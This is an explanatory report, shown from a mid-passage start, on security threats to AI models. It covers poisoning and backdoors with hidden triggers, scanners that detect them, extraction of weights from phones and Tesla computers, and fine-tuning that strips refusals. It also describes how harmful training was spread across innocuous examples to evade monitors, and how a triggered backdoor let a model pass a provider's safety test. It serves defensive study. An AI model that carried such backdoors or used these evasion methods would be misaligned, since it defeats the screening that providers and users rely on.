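Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team taught a Llama model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The altered model did about as well on standard tests as one fine-tuned without the poisoned examples.

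An attacker can easily write 250 web pages but may struggle to get them past a developer's data filters. Producing gibberish is a crude behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether a subtler one, such as sabotaging a task for a particular company, would need more examples. They also did not test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

### Whether more training removes a backdoor

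Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites work by Anthropic in which a range of safety-training methods failed to remove one. A likely reason is that training corrects the answers a model gives to the training prompts. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, the model already answers them well, so the training has no bad behaviour to correct.

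Continued training on clean text can weaken a backdoor even if no one is trying to remove it. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then trained the model on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. They call earlier findings on whether backdoors persist inconclusive.

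Specialised methods do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews one, targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations to provoke bad behaviour and then trains the model to resist. It improved backdoor removal in the models tested, even though the defenders didn't know the trigger.

Backdoors are much easier to remove when defenders know the trigger. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme on hidden backdoors called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that reconstructed triggers in older kinds of language model and used them to train the backdoors away. The triggers' success rate fell from 98.7% to 5.8%. But the report calls complete removal an unsolved problem, because defenders can't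 be certain that nothing remains.

Even someone who knows the trigger must take care to find the right part of the model to change. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched language when a prompt contained a trigger. Certain internal features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Erasing some other features suppressed it.

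### How well scanners find backdoors

Microsoft's scanner looks for the trigger by using a model's tendency to memorise its training data. When prompted with only the markers that normally frame a chat, a backdoored model tends to repeat fragments of the examples that created the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects this text, picks out suspicious strings and tests the model's reaction to each. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its answer unusually predictable. The scanner needs the model's weights but no further training, and the user doesn't have to know what the backdoor does.

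*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports tests of the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. When the backdoor produced a fixed answer, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. When the backdoor made the model write insecure code, which varies from one request to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

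Thirteen clean models are too few to show that a scanner's false alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. The rate matters a lot for a site the size of Hugging Face. If 10 of 10,000 models had backdoors, a scanner that caught 88% of those but also flagged 5% of the clean ones would produce about 9 correct warnings and 500 false ones.

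Because the scanner relies on memorised text, it may also fail with less conventional triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered only one part of the scanner's method on one model, but the result fits Microsoft's warning that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed answers.

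A scanner called BAIT looks for the hidden answer instead of the trigger. Its designers, who took part in TrojAI, noticed that training a model to recite a fixed sentence makes each word a strong predictor of the next. If BAIT adds the first fragment of that sentence after an ordinary prompt, the model tends to complete the sentence, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each fragment in the model's vocabulary as a possible beginning and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns a suspiciously high probability.

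Reese and colleagues include an account by BAIT's designers of tests on 125 models, about half of them backdoored. The tests measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a scanner rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. BAIT scored 0.98, while older methods averaged 0.61 and guessing would score 0.5. BAIT also scored 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model round.

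Yet the same report calls large language models a "security crisis" and says new attacks make traditional detection obsolete. Both claims can be true, because BAIT's test models all had fixed target sentences, while the crisis concerns subtler attacks triggered by abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. BAIT has no single sentence to recover if a backdoor makes a model slightly worse at reviewing contracts from one company.

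Defenders don't always need the exact trigger to activate a backdoor. Microsoft found that fragments of a trigger often work, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also set it off. But whether inexact triggers work depends on how the model was trained. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, similar-looking triggers mostly failed to activate the backdoor, so a scanner can't reliably find backdoors by trying approximate triggers.

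Another approach is to monitor a model's activations while it runs and alert the user when a backdoor is triggered. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites detectors that did this with an ROC-AUC above 0.99 on models that researchers had backdoored. These detectors can protect a user who doesn't know the trigger, if real backdoors leave similar traces.

### Checking the file and checking the behaviour

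A user can check whether a downloaded file is the one its publisher released by computing its hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and comparing it with the hash the publisher announced. Under the common SHA-256 standard, the hash is 64 characters long. Changing even one weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one.

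But an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the announced hash. Model signing addresses this by having the publisher sign the hash with a secret key. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, but an attacker without the secret key can't produce a valid signature in the publisher's name.

A signature would not have helped someone who trusted "EleuterAI", since Mithril Security could have signed its own file under that name. The original publisher's signature also doesn't cover the many compressed or fine-tuned copies that other people make, because any change to the file invalidates the signature, so users of those copies have to trust whoever made them. If poisoned web text got into the original training data, the publisher's signature on the finished model will still be valid.

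Opening a downloaded model file can also run hostile code. Many older models come in a format called pickle, the standard way to save objects in the Python programming language. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can make the computer run other code. An attacker can therefore take over a machine as soon as its owner loads the model. Microsoft treats such code as ordinary malware and recommends conventional scanning.

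The safetensors format largely avoids the problem because it stores only the weights and a description of how to arrange them. Loading the file copies numbers into memory without running any code from the publisher. Some models come with separate program files, which still need checking, as do any extensions and standing instructions that a user installs alongside the model.

Both checks are manageable because they concern only the file. Two hashes can be compared exactly, and a file format can exclude instructions altogether. Neither check shows whether the model behaves as its publisher claims. PoisonGPT could have been distributed as a signed safetensors file and still given the wrong answer about the Moon.

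Checking behaviour is much harder because nobody can try every possible prompt. Even a strange reaction doesn't prove sabotage. Reese and colleagues found that models learn accidental shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers can exploit these "natural Trojans" much like planted ones. A scanner may therefore find a real weakness in a model that nobody has tampered with.

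### Comparing a model with its original

Anyone who has both the altered model and the original can subtract one set of weights from the other. With a ROME edit, the difference would be zero everywhere except in one weight matrix, where it would be a column multiplied by a row. This would be strong evidence of a deliberate edit. They could then ask both models the same questions and look for disagreements, although they would still have to guess which subject the edit concerned.

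The comparison reveals less when the uploader says they fine-tuned the model, for example to improve its Portuguese. Honest fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, and a backdoor could be among those changes. Comparing the models' answers can expose the backdoor only if the test prompts include the trigger.

An investigator without the original model can't subtract its weights from the altered ones, but some edits still leave traces. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), the simple form of a ROME edit can help identify the changed layer, and the edited grid of weights can help identify the kind of fact involved. These clues are specific to ROME. Reese and colleagues found that searching weights for statistical oddities worked best on smaller models and when investigators had a set of reference models. It worked much less well on large, complex models.

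An investigator might instead try to find the original model. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. Testing one pair takes little computation, but mapping all of Hugging Face would require millions of comparisons. The methods also work poorly when someone has merged several models or trained a new model on an old one's answers. A developer can add a watermark in advance, which is a distinctive pattern in a model's weights or behaviour, but compression, fine-tuning and merging can make current watermarks undetectable.

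Publishing the training data and code doesn't prove that they produced a given model. Huynh and Hardouin point out that random variation in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce the same weights, and that repeating the training would often cost too much. Cryptographers are working on proofs of training, which would let a developer show that a model came from a particular process without revealing everything about it. Producing such a proof for a model with billions of weights currently takes far too much computation.

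Developers have so far said little publicly about this. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released in 2025 and found no mention of methods for tracing a model's origin as a safety measure.

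## Models inside phones and cars

Unlike publishers of open weights, many app developers, phone makers and carmakers would prefer that people not open the model files they distribute. The buyer can keep the device for years and take it apart, so its protections have to work without any help from the maker.

An owner might want to extract a usable copy of the model's weights, or to make the device run weights that the maker didn't supply. Encryption makes the first harder and digital signatures make the second harder, but a device can be well protected against one and poorly protected against the other.

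### Why encryption stops helping once a model runs

An app's model usually comes in the installation package with the images and sounds, or the app downloads it later. Anyone can unpack the package on a computer, but if the developer has encrypted the model, the file is unreadable without the key.

But a phone can't do ordinary arithmetic with encrypted weights. To detect a face in a photo, the processor multiplies numbers from the photo by the unencrypted weights, so the app first has to decrypt the file into the phone's memory. An owner with enough control over the phone can read that memory. Some methods can calculate with encrypted numbers, but *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) rules them out for phones because they take too much computation.

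Encryption therefore protects a model in storage and during download, but not while it is in use. Adding more layers of encryption doesn't change this, because the app has to remove them all to run the model. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) describe a loan app that encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive too. They still found the decrypted models in memory.

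### What researchers recovered from Android apps

Sun and colleagues were the first to measure on a large scale how well apps protect their models. They collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and found 1,468 that contained models. The apps typically used these models to recognise faces, read bank cards and check that the camera was pointed at a live person instead of a photograph.

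To find out which models were encrypted, the team measured each file's entropy, which is higher the more evenly the file uses all possible byte values. Encrypted files come very close to the maximum of 8 bits per byte, while the unencrypted model files mostly fell between 3.5 and 7.5. By this test, 602 of the apps (41%) had unprotected models.

The researchers then tried to recover protected models from memory with widely available tools, allowing two hours per app. They tried 82 apps but got the model to run in just 29, partly because some apps required a local phone number or bank account. They recovered models from 18 apps, which is 62% of the 29 (the paper gives 66%) and 22% of the 82. Neither percentage is a good estimate for protected apps in general, because the team chose many apps with popular models and kept its methods simple.

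One leak can affect many apps, because developers buy models from the same few suppliers. Sun and colleagues put the number affected at 347, counting every app that used the same models with the same protection. One supplier charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for a licence to use its models offline, so stealing them could save a lot of money. A stolen face-checking model would also let a fraudster test altered photographs at home before trying one on a bank.

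These apps are now several years old. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review from 2026, describes a larger study that examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. The review also describes DeMistify, a tool that extracts models and automatically writes the scripts needed to reuse them. The larger study counted models, while the earlier one mainly counted apps, so comparing their totals doesn't show whether protection has improved.

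### Apple's built-in models

Phones also contain models that are part of the operating system. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,137 model files from Apple's phones, tablets, computers and television boxes. These are small models for particular jobs, such as sorting text messages, predicting when a battery should finish charging and listening for the phrase that wakes Siri. Many of the files are copies of the same model for different devices.

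The researchers classed 368 of the files as exposing their weights, and their software detected no encryption in any of them. Of the 281 separate weight files that the software counted as readable, 43 qualified only because the sampled numbers were all identical, which is poor evidence that they were weights. Excluding those leaves 238.

Someone who has a copy of a model can look for inputs that fool it. Agyemang and colleagues did this with the filter that sorts text messages in Indian English. Alterations that a reader wouldn't see changed its answer for 13 of 20 test messages. Twenty messages are too few to estimate how often this would work in practice. A spammer could use the same trick without touching the recipient's phone or changing the model on it.

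### Getting a phone to accept a changed model

Apple's built-in models are much harder to change than to read because of secure boot, a chain of checks that runs each time a device starts. Permanent code inside the chip checks the maker's signature on the first program it loads, that program checks the next one, and so on up to the operating system. If someone has altered a program in the chain, its signature no longer matches and the device does not run it.

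On an iPhone, the checks extend to a sealed part of the storage that holds the operating system and many of its models. The phone verifies the seal when it starts and blocks changes to that storage while it runs. According to Agyemang and colleagues, someone with full administrator rights on an ordinary iPhone can read every model but can't rewrite the sealed ones.

The researchers got further on a jailbroken iPhone, one whose owner has bypassed Apple's restrictions. They suspended the seal and edited a model that helps decide how the phone presents suggestions. Changing four weights, which take up 16 of the 208 bytes in the model's weight file, reversed its answer for seven of eight test inputs. The phone ran the altered weights. Restarting it restored the seal and the original answers, but they argue that someone who controls the start-up process could make such a change last.

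This experiment used a simulated phone, and the team queried the model directly instead of watching the phone act on a false answer. They didn't report the missing check to Apple, because exploiting it already requires control of the phone. They recommend that the phone check each model file's hash when loading it, which would have caught all their edits. This would stop an attacker who can alter files but not the program that checks them, though an attacker who controls the whole operating system could remove the check. Apple also marks a few models as suitable for retraining on the phone, and a fixed hash wouldn't work for those because they are meant to change.

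### Language models on phones

Google and Apple now also offer general language models that run on phones, including Google's Gemini Nano. The measurements above cover much smaller, single-purpose models, so they are weak evidence about how well the makers protect these larger ones, but the basic difficulty is the same. *TZ-LLM* (2025), which proposes protecting phone language models with the security hardware in Arm processors, warns that owners can jailbreak phones and that a leaked model could cost its developer millions of dollars. A model that a browser downloads to a personal computer is probably even more exposed, because the owner normally has administrator rights.

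Anyone who recovered such a model in a usable form could fine-tune it or remove its refusals as they would with an open-weight model. The altered copy would run on their own computer, but getting the original phone to use it would be a separate problem.

### The break-in to Tesla's driving computer

Tesla's Autopilot, which assists the driver with steering and braking, runs on a computer inside the car. Tesla protects this computer far more carefully than most app developers protect their models, but researchers at Technische Universität Berlin have successfully attacked its chips. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) defeated secure boot on an Nvidia chip that Tesla had used in earlier cars. Tesla later designed its own chip, and in December 2023 researchers from the same university presented a successful attack on that too.

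They used voltage glitching, which briefly interrupts a chip's power supply to make the chip commit an error. If the interruption comes just as the chip is checking a signature, the chip may accept software it should reject. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024) explains that the team used this to start a recovery version of the computer's operating system instead of the usual locked-down one. The recovery version allowed them to log in.

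The attack required physical access to the computer, and the researchers had to modify its circuit board. The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode* reports that they bought a board from a scrap dealer and spent a few hundred euros on tools. The low price understates the difficulty a little, because they also needed specialist knowledge and several months to get the electronics right. Keysight claims that any professional hardware laboratory could easily repeat the work with modern equipment. Keysight sells such equipment, but the claim is believable because the technique is old.

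The Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the team's summary of its talk, says the attack gave them full control of the system and access to its code and user data. They also extracted several cryptographic keys, including the one the computer uses to identify itself to Tesla. Keysight adds that they recovered video from the car's storage but could not access some of the data because it was encrypted. Neither account says they obtained the weights of Tesla's driving models. Notebookcheck reports that they activated "Elon mode", a hidden mode that gives the driver more control over the car's features. This changed a setting but did not modify the driving models.

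### How Tesla protects the weights

Some of the same researchers later attacked the next version of the computer. *Glitching AP4*, by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, reports that Tesla had added no new protection against glitching. Their automated equipment made 60,083 attempts at 33 a second and succeeded 292 times, or about once every six seconds. They measured this on only one chip, but it shows how little time an attack takes once somebody has spent months developing it.

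Tesla keeps the decrypted weights out of ordinary memory. The car downloads the weights in encrypted form and gets the key from Tesla's servers, encrypted so that only that car's chip can decrypt it. The car then stores its own encrypted copy of the key. When it needs the weights, it decrypts them inside the secure memory of the processor that runs the driving models, and the decrypted weights never leave that memory.

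The key was less well protected. One of the chip's other processors holds it unencrypted in memory, and Kühnapfel and colleagues list it among the secrets an attacker can extract. Somebody with the key could presumably decrypt the weights as they arrive. The chip's most basic keys seem to be safe, because they stay in hardware that lets software use them without reading them. Tesla could have handled the weight key similarly, and the researchers recommend doing so wherever possible.

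Their slides don't report decrypting a driving model or running a modified one in a car. To change one usefully, an attacker with the key would still need to work out the model's format and retrain it on suitable driving data, and a mistake could kill someone.

### What Tesla and the chip makers could repair

The group's work on another Tesla computer gives the clearest account of what a maker can fix afterwards. In *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023*, Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues (2023) used voltage glitching to take control of the AMD-based computer that runs the car's screen and entertainment system. They set out to switch on rear seat heaters that the owner hadn't paid for.

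The slides describe the weakness as "not software-patchable by anyone". The glitch affects permanent code that runs before any updated software loads, and an update can't change how a chip reacts when its power drops. A chip maker can add protection to later chips, but that doesn't help cars already on the road. Updates can fix ordinary software flaws, and the slides mention one from 2019 that AMD fixed this way.

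Tesla could still limit what a successful attack achieves. It told Werling and colleagues that since a 2022 software release, changing the seat heater setting has required a valid signature, so control of the entertainment computer is no longer enough. An attacker also has to repeat the attack each time that computer starts, although a changed setting stays changed. The researchers extracted the credentials that identify the car to Tesla's servers. Tesla uses these to authorise or withdraw services, so it has some power over a car whose computer it can't repair, but none over a copy of the software or weights on somebody's hard drive.

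Some people would not want Autopilot's security to be perfect. The team points out that it also keeps outsiders from camera recordings and sensor data that could help explain crashes. Investigators could get these from Tesla, but they would then depend on the company whose product they were investigating.

### Shielding part of a model

Phone makers could run the entire model inside a trusted execution environment, a shielded part of the processor, so that decrypted weights never appear in ordinary memory. But this part usually has little memory and can't easily use the graphics chip that makes models fast. A language model with 8 billion weights needs 8 GB even at one byte per weight. Zhang and colleagues cite a slowdown of up to 50 times for shielding a whole model.

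Several research groups therefore proposed shielding only part of the model, such as the last layers or the largest weights, and running the rest on the graphics chip. They assumed the exposed part would be of little use on its own. Zhang and colleagues tested five such schemes against an attacker who also had a public model of the same type. Such an attacker is realistic because companies often make their models by fine-tuning a public one. The attacker copied the exposed weights, filled the gaps from the public model and trained the result on a small number of the protected model's answers.

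The resulting copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as those an attacker could make when the whole model was shielded. With no shielding, the figure was 4.24, so the schemes gave very little protection. Fine-tuning can spread private information through all of a model's layers, so hiding only some of them leaves the information in the rest exposed.

Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing the model before training it. The developer leaves a public model unchanged on the graphics chip and trains small private additions that fit in the shielded part. In their tests, this protected the private weights as well as full shielding did, with less than a tenth of the overhead of the earlier schemes and no loss of accuracy. The method suits a company that adapts a public model, but it wouldn't help a developer who wants to keep the entire model secret.

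### Disguising the weights

Another approach is to disguise the weights before passing them to the graphics chip. Suppose the input is X = (1, 2) and one column of the weight grid W is (3, 4). The correct result is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. The shielded part adds a secret column R = (5, −1) to the weights and hands over (8, 3). The graphics chip calculates 1 × 8 + 2 × 3 = 14. The shielded part works out the secret column's contribution, 1 × 5 + 2 × (−1) = 3, and subtracts it to get 11. In general,

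X(W + R) − XR = XW

A completely random R disguises the weights strongly, but calculating XR takes as much work as calculating XW, so the shielded part could calculate XW itself with no extra work. Practical schemes use an R with a simpler structure. For example, if R has the form of a rank-16 LoRA add-on and the grid is 4,096 wide, the shielded part does less than 1% of that work, but R disguises the weights in only 16 of the grid's 4,096 independent directions.

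Some schemes also shuffle the columns of W and multiply each by a secret number. Doubling the column (3, 4) gives (6, 8), which points the same way. If the public model the company started from has a column (3.1, 3.9), the cosine similarity between that column and (6, 8) is above 0.999, so an attacker can match the two.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that many published schemes combine these few disguises. Their attack exploits what the disguises leave visible, then repairs the recovered model with a little fine-tuning. It produced close copies of models protected by earlier schemes, including three published in 2025. The largest model they tested had 1.5 billion weights.

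Zhou and colleagues' improved disguise also mixes the rows and columns together. On average, it reduced the copies' accuracy to about what an attacker could reach without seeing any weights. But they tested it only against their existing attack, without adapting that attack to the new disguise. They don't claim that the disguise is secure in general, and earlier schemes also looked secure until somebody designed an attack for them.

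### Keeping a feature on a server

A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the model on a server and sending only the answers to the device. Sun and colleagues found 1,341 apps that used models on the servers of Google, Amazon or Baidu, almost as many as the 1,468 with models on the phone, and 182 apps did both. A model on a server needs no protection from the phone's owner, and the developer can correct it for everyone at once. But the feature stops working without a connection, the user's data has to leave the phone, and a car can't wait for a distant server before deciding to brake.

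The apps in that study used servers mostly for speech and text, but ran checks that the user was a live person on the phone itself. More than 100 of the apps with models on the phone offered banking or loans. Unless the lender repeats the check elsewhere, it is relying on a model on the phone of the person whose identity it wants to verify.

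## Closed models that customers may fine-tune

Some providers keep a model's weights on their own servers but let customers fine-tune a private version of the model. For example, businesses use these services to make a model translate in a particular style or sort documents into their own categories. By contrast, the owner of a phone or car with a built-in model has the model's file but may be unable to open or change it.

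### How a fine-tuning job works

OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the process. The customer uploads a file of at least ten examples, though OpenAI suggests starting with 50, and chooses a base model. OpenAI trains the model on its servers, which took about 15 minutes for a small job shown in the guide. The customer then receives the new model's name and includes it in requests to OpenAI.

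Because everything happens on the provider's machines, the provider can intervene at each stage:

| Stage | What the provider can do |
|---|---|
| Sign-up | Decide who may fine-tune, and which models |
| Upload | Read the examples and reject the file |
| Training | Control the training settings and add examples of refusals |
| Evaluation | Test the finished variant and block it |
| Use | Filter questions and answers, and watch for abuse |
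| Afterwards | Suspend the customer or switch the variant off |

Providers that screen training examples may still accept some bad ones. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation as saying that the company rejects a file if "too many" of its examples break the company's rules. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, a fine-tuning job fails if the examples contain harmful content above a set level of severity. Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure, such as violence or self-harm, and doesn't charge for the job. It also tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it.

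### Ten examples for less than 20 cents

An early fine-tuning service gave little protection against harmful changes. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers, for less than $0.20.

The researchers tested the model on 330 other harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of prohibited use. GPT-4, a more capable OpenAI model, rated each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers rated 5 rose from 1.8% before fine-tuning to 88.8% afterwards, and to 91.8% when the model was fine-tuned on 100 examples instead of ten. The ten examples had evidently taught the model to comply with harmful requests in general, since none of them appeared in the test.

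The same fine-tuning with ten examples raised the share for the open 7-billion-weight Llama 2 from 0.3% to 50.0%, and 50 examples raised it to 80.3%. The closed model was therefore no harder to change than the open one, and the customer didn't need a suitable computer or any training code.

OpenAI already screened training files, but as far as the researchers could tell, its screening flagged none of their 100 harmful examples. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 21% of the harmful answers, but GPT-4 gave all 100 examples the highest harmfulness score. Screening every file with GPT-4 would have caught this attack, but it would have cost more. Any screening also requires the provider to inspect the customer's data, which a hospital or law firm may not accept.

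In a policy brief on these findings, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) argued that closed models with fine-tuning services are much closer to open models in risk. This was a fair description of how easily a customer could remove refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it is less convincing about who controls the altered model. Somebody who removes the refusals from Llama 2 can post the result for others to download, whereas the altered GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed on OpenAI's servers, where the company could shut it down.

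### Innocent training data

Customers can also weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. After a single pass through Alpaca, the share of harmful requests that got the most harmful kind of answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. The starting figures differ because the team used a different system prompt for each collection. Llama 2 also became more harmful, though the increase was smaller.

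Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes. New training may overwrite some of what the model learned during refusal training, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training only on helpful answers may also push a model towards helping with every request. More aggressive training settings tended to do more damage, so a provider can partly control the damage by restricting the settings that customers may choose. At the time, OpenAI let customers set only the number of passes through the data.

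The fine-tuned models were consistently more likely to comply with harmful requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other kinds. A customer who checked a new model with a few questions about violence might not notice that its safeguards had weakened. The researchers imagine a school that fine-tunes a chatbot for its pupils and assumes the original safeguards still work. The school would be harming its own users and might be legally liable.

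Providers can partly restore safety by adding harmful requests paired with refusals to the customer's examples. When Qi and colleagues added 100 of these pairs to their 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful responses fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding 500 to the Alpaca dataset reduced the share from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did no better. None of the mixtures restored the original level of safety. Still, a provider can require every customer to use such a mixture, which it can't do when people train a downloaded model themselves.

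### When a narrow task changes general behaviour

Some training data does more than weaken refusals. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly in conversations about other subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises their experiment, in which they trained several models on programming examples whose answers contained security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise troubling responses to general questions unrelated to programming.

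The effect was strongest in OpenAI's closed GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. So it isn't limited to one company's models or to one way of releasing them.

Betley and colleagues included two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so training on programming alone wasn't enough to cause it. Fine-tuning on insecure code did not produce it either when the examples presented the code as educational. This second control is more informative because the model still learned to write flawed code. The difference was in the setting. Giving a student a flawed program to study is helpful, but giving it to an unsuspecting customer does harm.

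One plausible explanation is that the model learns something general about how to treat the user, as well as a way of writing code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes the effect as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training. The two explanations are compatible, but if erosion is the cause, it must depend on what the examples imply and not just on the amount of new training, because training on secure code didn't have the same effect.

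Providers will find this kind of data hard to screen. A program with a security flaw contains no threats, insults or instructions for violence, so a filter that looks for those will pass it. A company might create such a file accidentally by training a model on years of its own careless code, though the summary of the experiment doesn't show how many flawed examples it would take. Testing the fine-tuned model is more promising, if the test includes ordinary questions as well as harmful requests.

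### Harm spread over many examples

Researchers have repeatedly got harmful training past providers' screening. One common type of check judges each training example, or each later question and answer, separately. Davies and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, call this pointwise detection and argue that it can always be evaded.

A set of training examples can teach a model something harmful even if every example is an ordinary exchange that the provider's rules allow. The harm lies in a pattern across the set, so a check that sees one example at a time can't detect it, however thorough the check is. Similarly, if a bank investigates only single deposits of more than $10,000, a customer can pay in $108,000 through twelve deposits of $9,000. The bank's clerks would have to compare deposits to notice.

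The team tested this on GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using multiple-choice questions about explosives that OpenAI's rules forbid. The fine-tuned models answered 98% of the questions correctly. The team then added two monitors of its own, which checked each exchange for rule-breaking and suspicious behaviour. With blocked answers counted as failures, the two versions of the attack still scored 97% and 82%. Two attacks from earlier research scored 16% and 34% under the same monitors, so the monitors were reasonably good at finding other kinds of misuse.

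The researchers had kept only questions that three leading models answered the same way, so the high scores show that fine-tuning got GPT-4o to reveal information it already had, not that it taught the model anything new about explosives. Picking one of four options is also much easier than writing out instructions. Davies and colleagues say the method should extend to longer answers, possibly with some loss of ability, but left those experiments to later work. They don't consider it the most practical attack available and don't expect publishing it to increase short-term risk.

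Their argument does not rule out checks that compare examples with one another, but these are harder to run. A file of 1,000 examples contains 499,500 pairs and over 166 million groups of three. Some harmless groups will look odd by chance, so searching more groups also risks more false alarms. The team found that an attacker could make the pattern harder for these checks to spot, too.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, propose having an AI agent review each fine-tuning job as a whole. The agent gets the full set of examples and the model as it was before and after training, and rates how risky the job is. They tested it on eight strong attacks and report that it can detect harmful fine-tuning before the provider deploys the model. Unlike a filter on the examples, the agent can question both versions of the model and notice that one has changed. Only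 the provider can do this before anyone uses the model.

### Testing and watching the finished variant

OpenAI now tests fine-tuned models in addition to screening the training files. It assesses each model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, violence and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories were responsible. Its documentation doesn't link this test to the findings of Qi and colleagues, who warned the company before publishing them. The test does address the weakness they found in 2023, since it can catch a harmful model whatever its training data looked like. None of the categories is specifically about malware or fraud, where training on harmless data did the most damage, though the one on illegal acts would presumably cover both.

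A backdoor can defeat a test like this. Qi and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of the test requests, not far above the original model's 1.8%. When they added a trigger to the same requests, the figure rose to 63.3%. A provider that didn't know the trigger might have approved the model.

Safety tests can also block honest customers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer says that a model for planning data analysis failed the safety test, and that an older set of examples that once passed now failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. It is only one customer's account, but it illustrates how much businesses using such a service depend on rules they can't see.

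Once a model is in use, the provider can monitor the requests people send it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a system that sorts requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI emails it a warning, and if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access. The system covers GPT-5 and later models, but the models OpenAI's guide offers for supervised fine-tuning are older, so *Safety checks* does not show that customers' fine-tuned models are monitored in the same way.

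A ban is effective only if the person can't return under another name. OpenAI encourages but doesn't require businesses to attach a code to each user's requests, so that it can block one person without cutting off the whole business. The code distinguishes accounts without proving who holds them, and OpenAI relies on the business to stop blocked users from opening new ones. Identity checks would make misuse harder than the codes do, but they would exclude some legitimate customers who can't or won't supply documents.

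### Who still sells fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages and will stop accepting new jobs on 6 January 2027. According to OpenAI, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026. Those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The choice of models was already narrow, as OpenAI's guide lists only GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, all from April 2025, for supervised fine-tuning. This limited what an attacker could gain, since nobody could use the service to alter the company's newest models.

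OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027, along with every fine-tuned version of them. A model that a customer fine-tunes just before the January training deadline will run for little more than a week unless the customer can arrange dedicated capacity. OpenAI gave three months' notice of the shutdown, although its stated policy is to give at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less.

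OpenAI scheduled customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for removal on 23 October 2026. This would also remove any harmful versions that OpenAI had failed to detect. Llama 2 is just as old, but people can still run modified copies of it.

OpenAI's notice covers only its own platform, so Microsoft may not have done the same. A Microsoft guide explains how customers with an Azure subscription can fine-tune models, using LoRA to reduce the cost. Davies and colleagues cite two similar services that were available in 2024, one from Google for its Gemini models and one from Amazon for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

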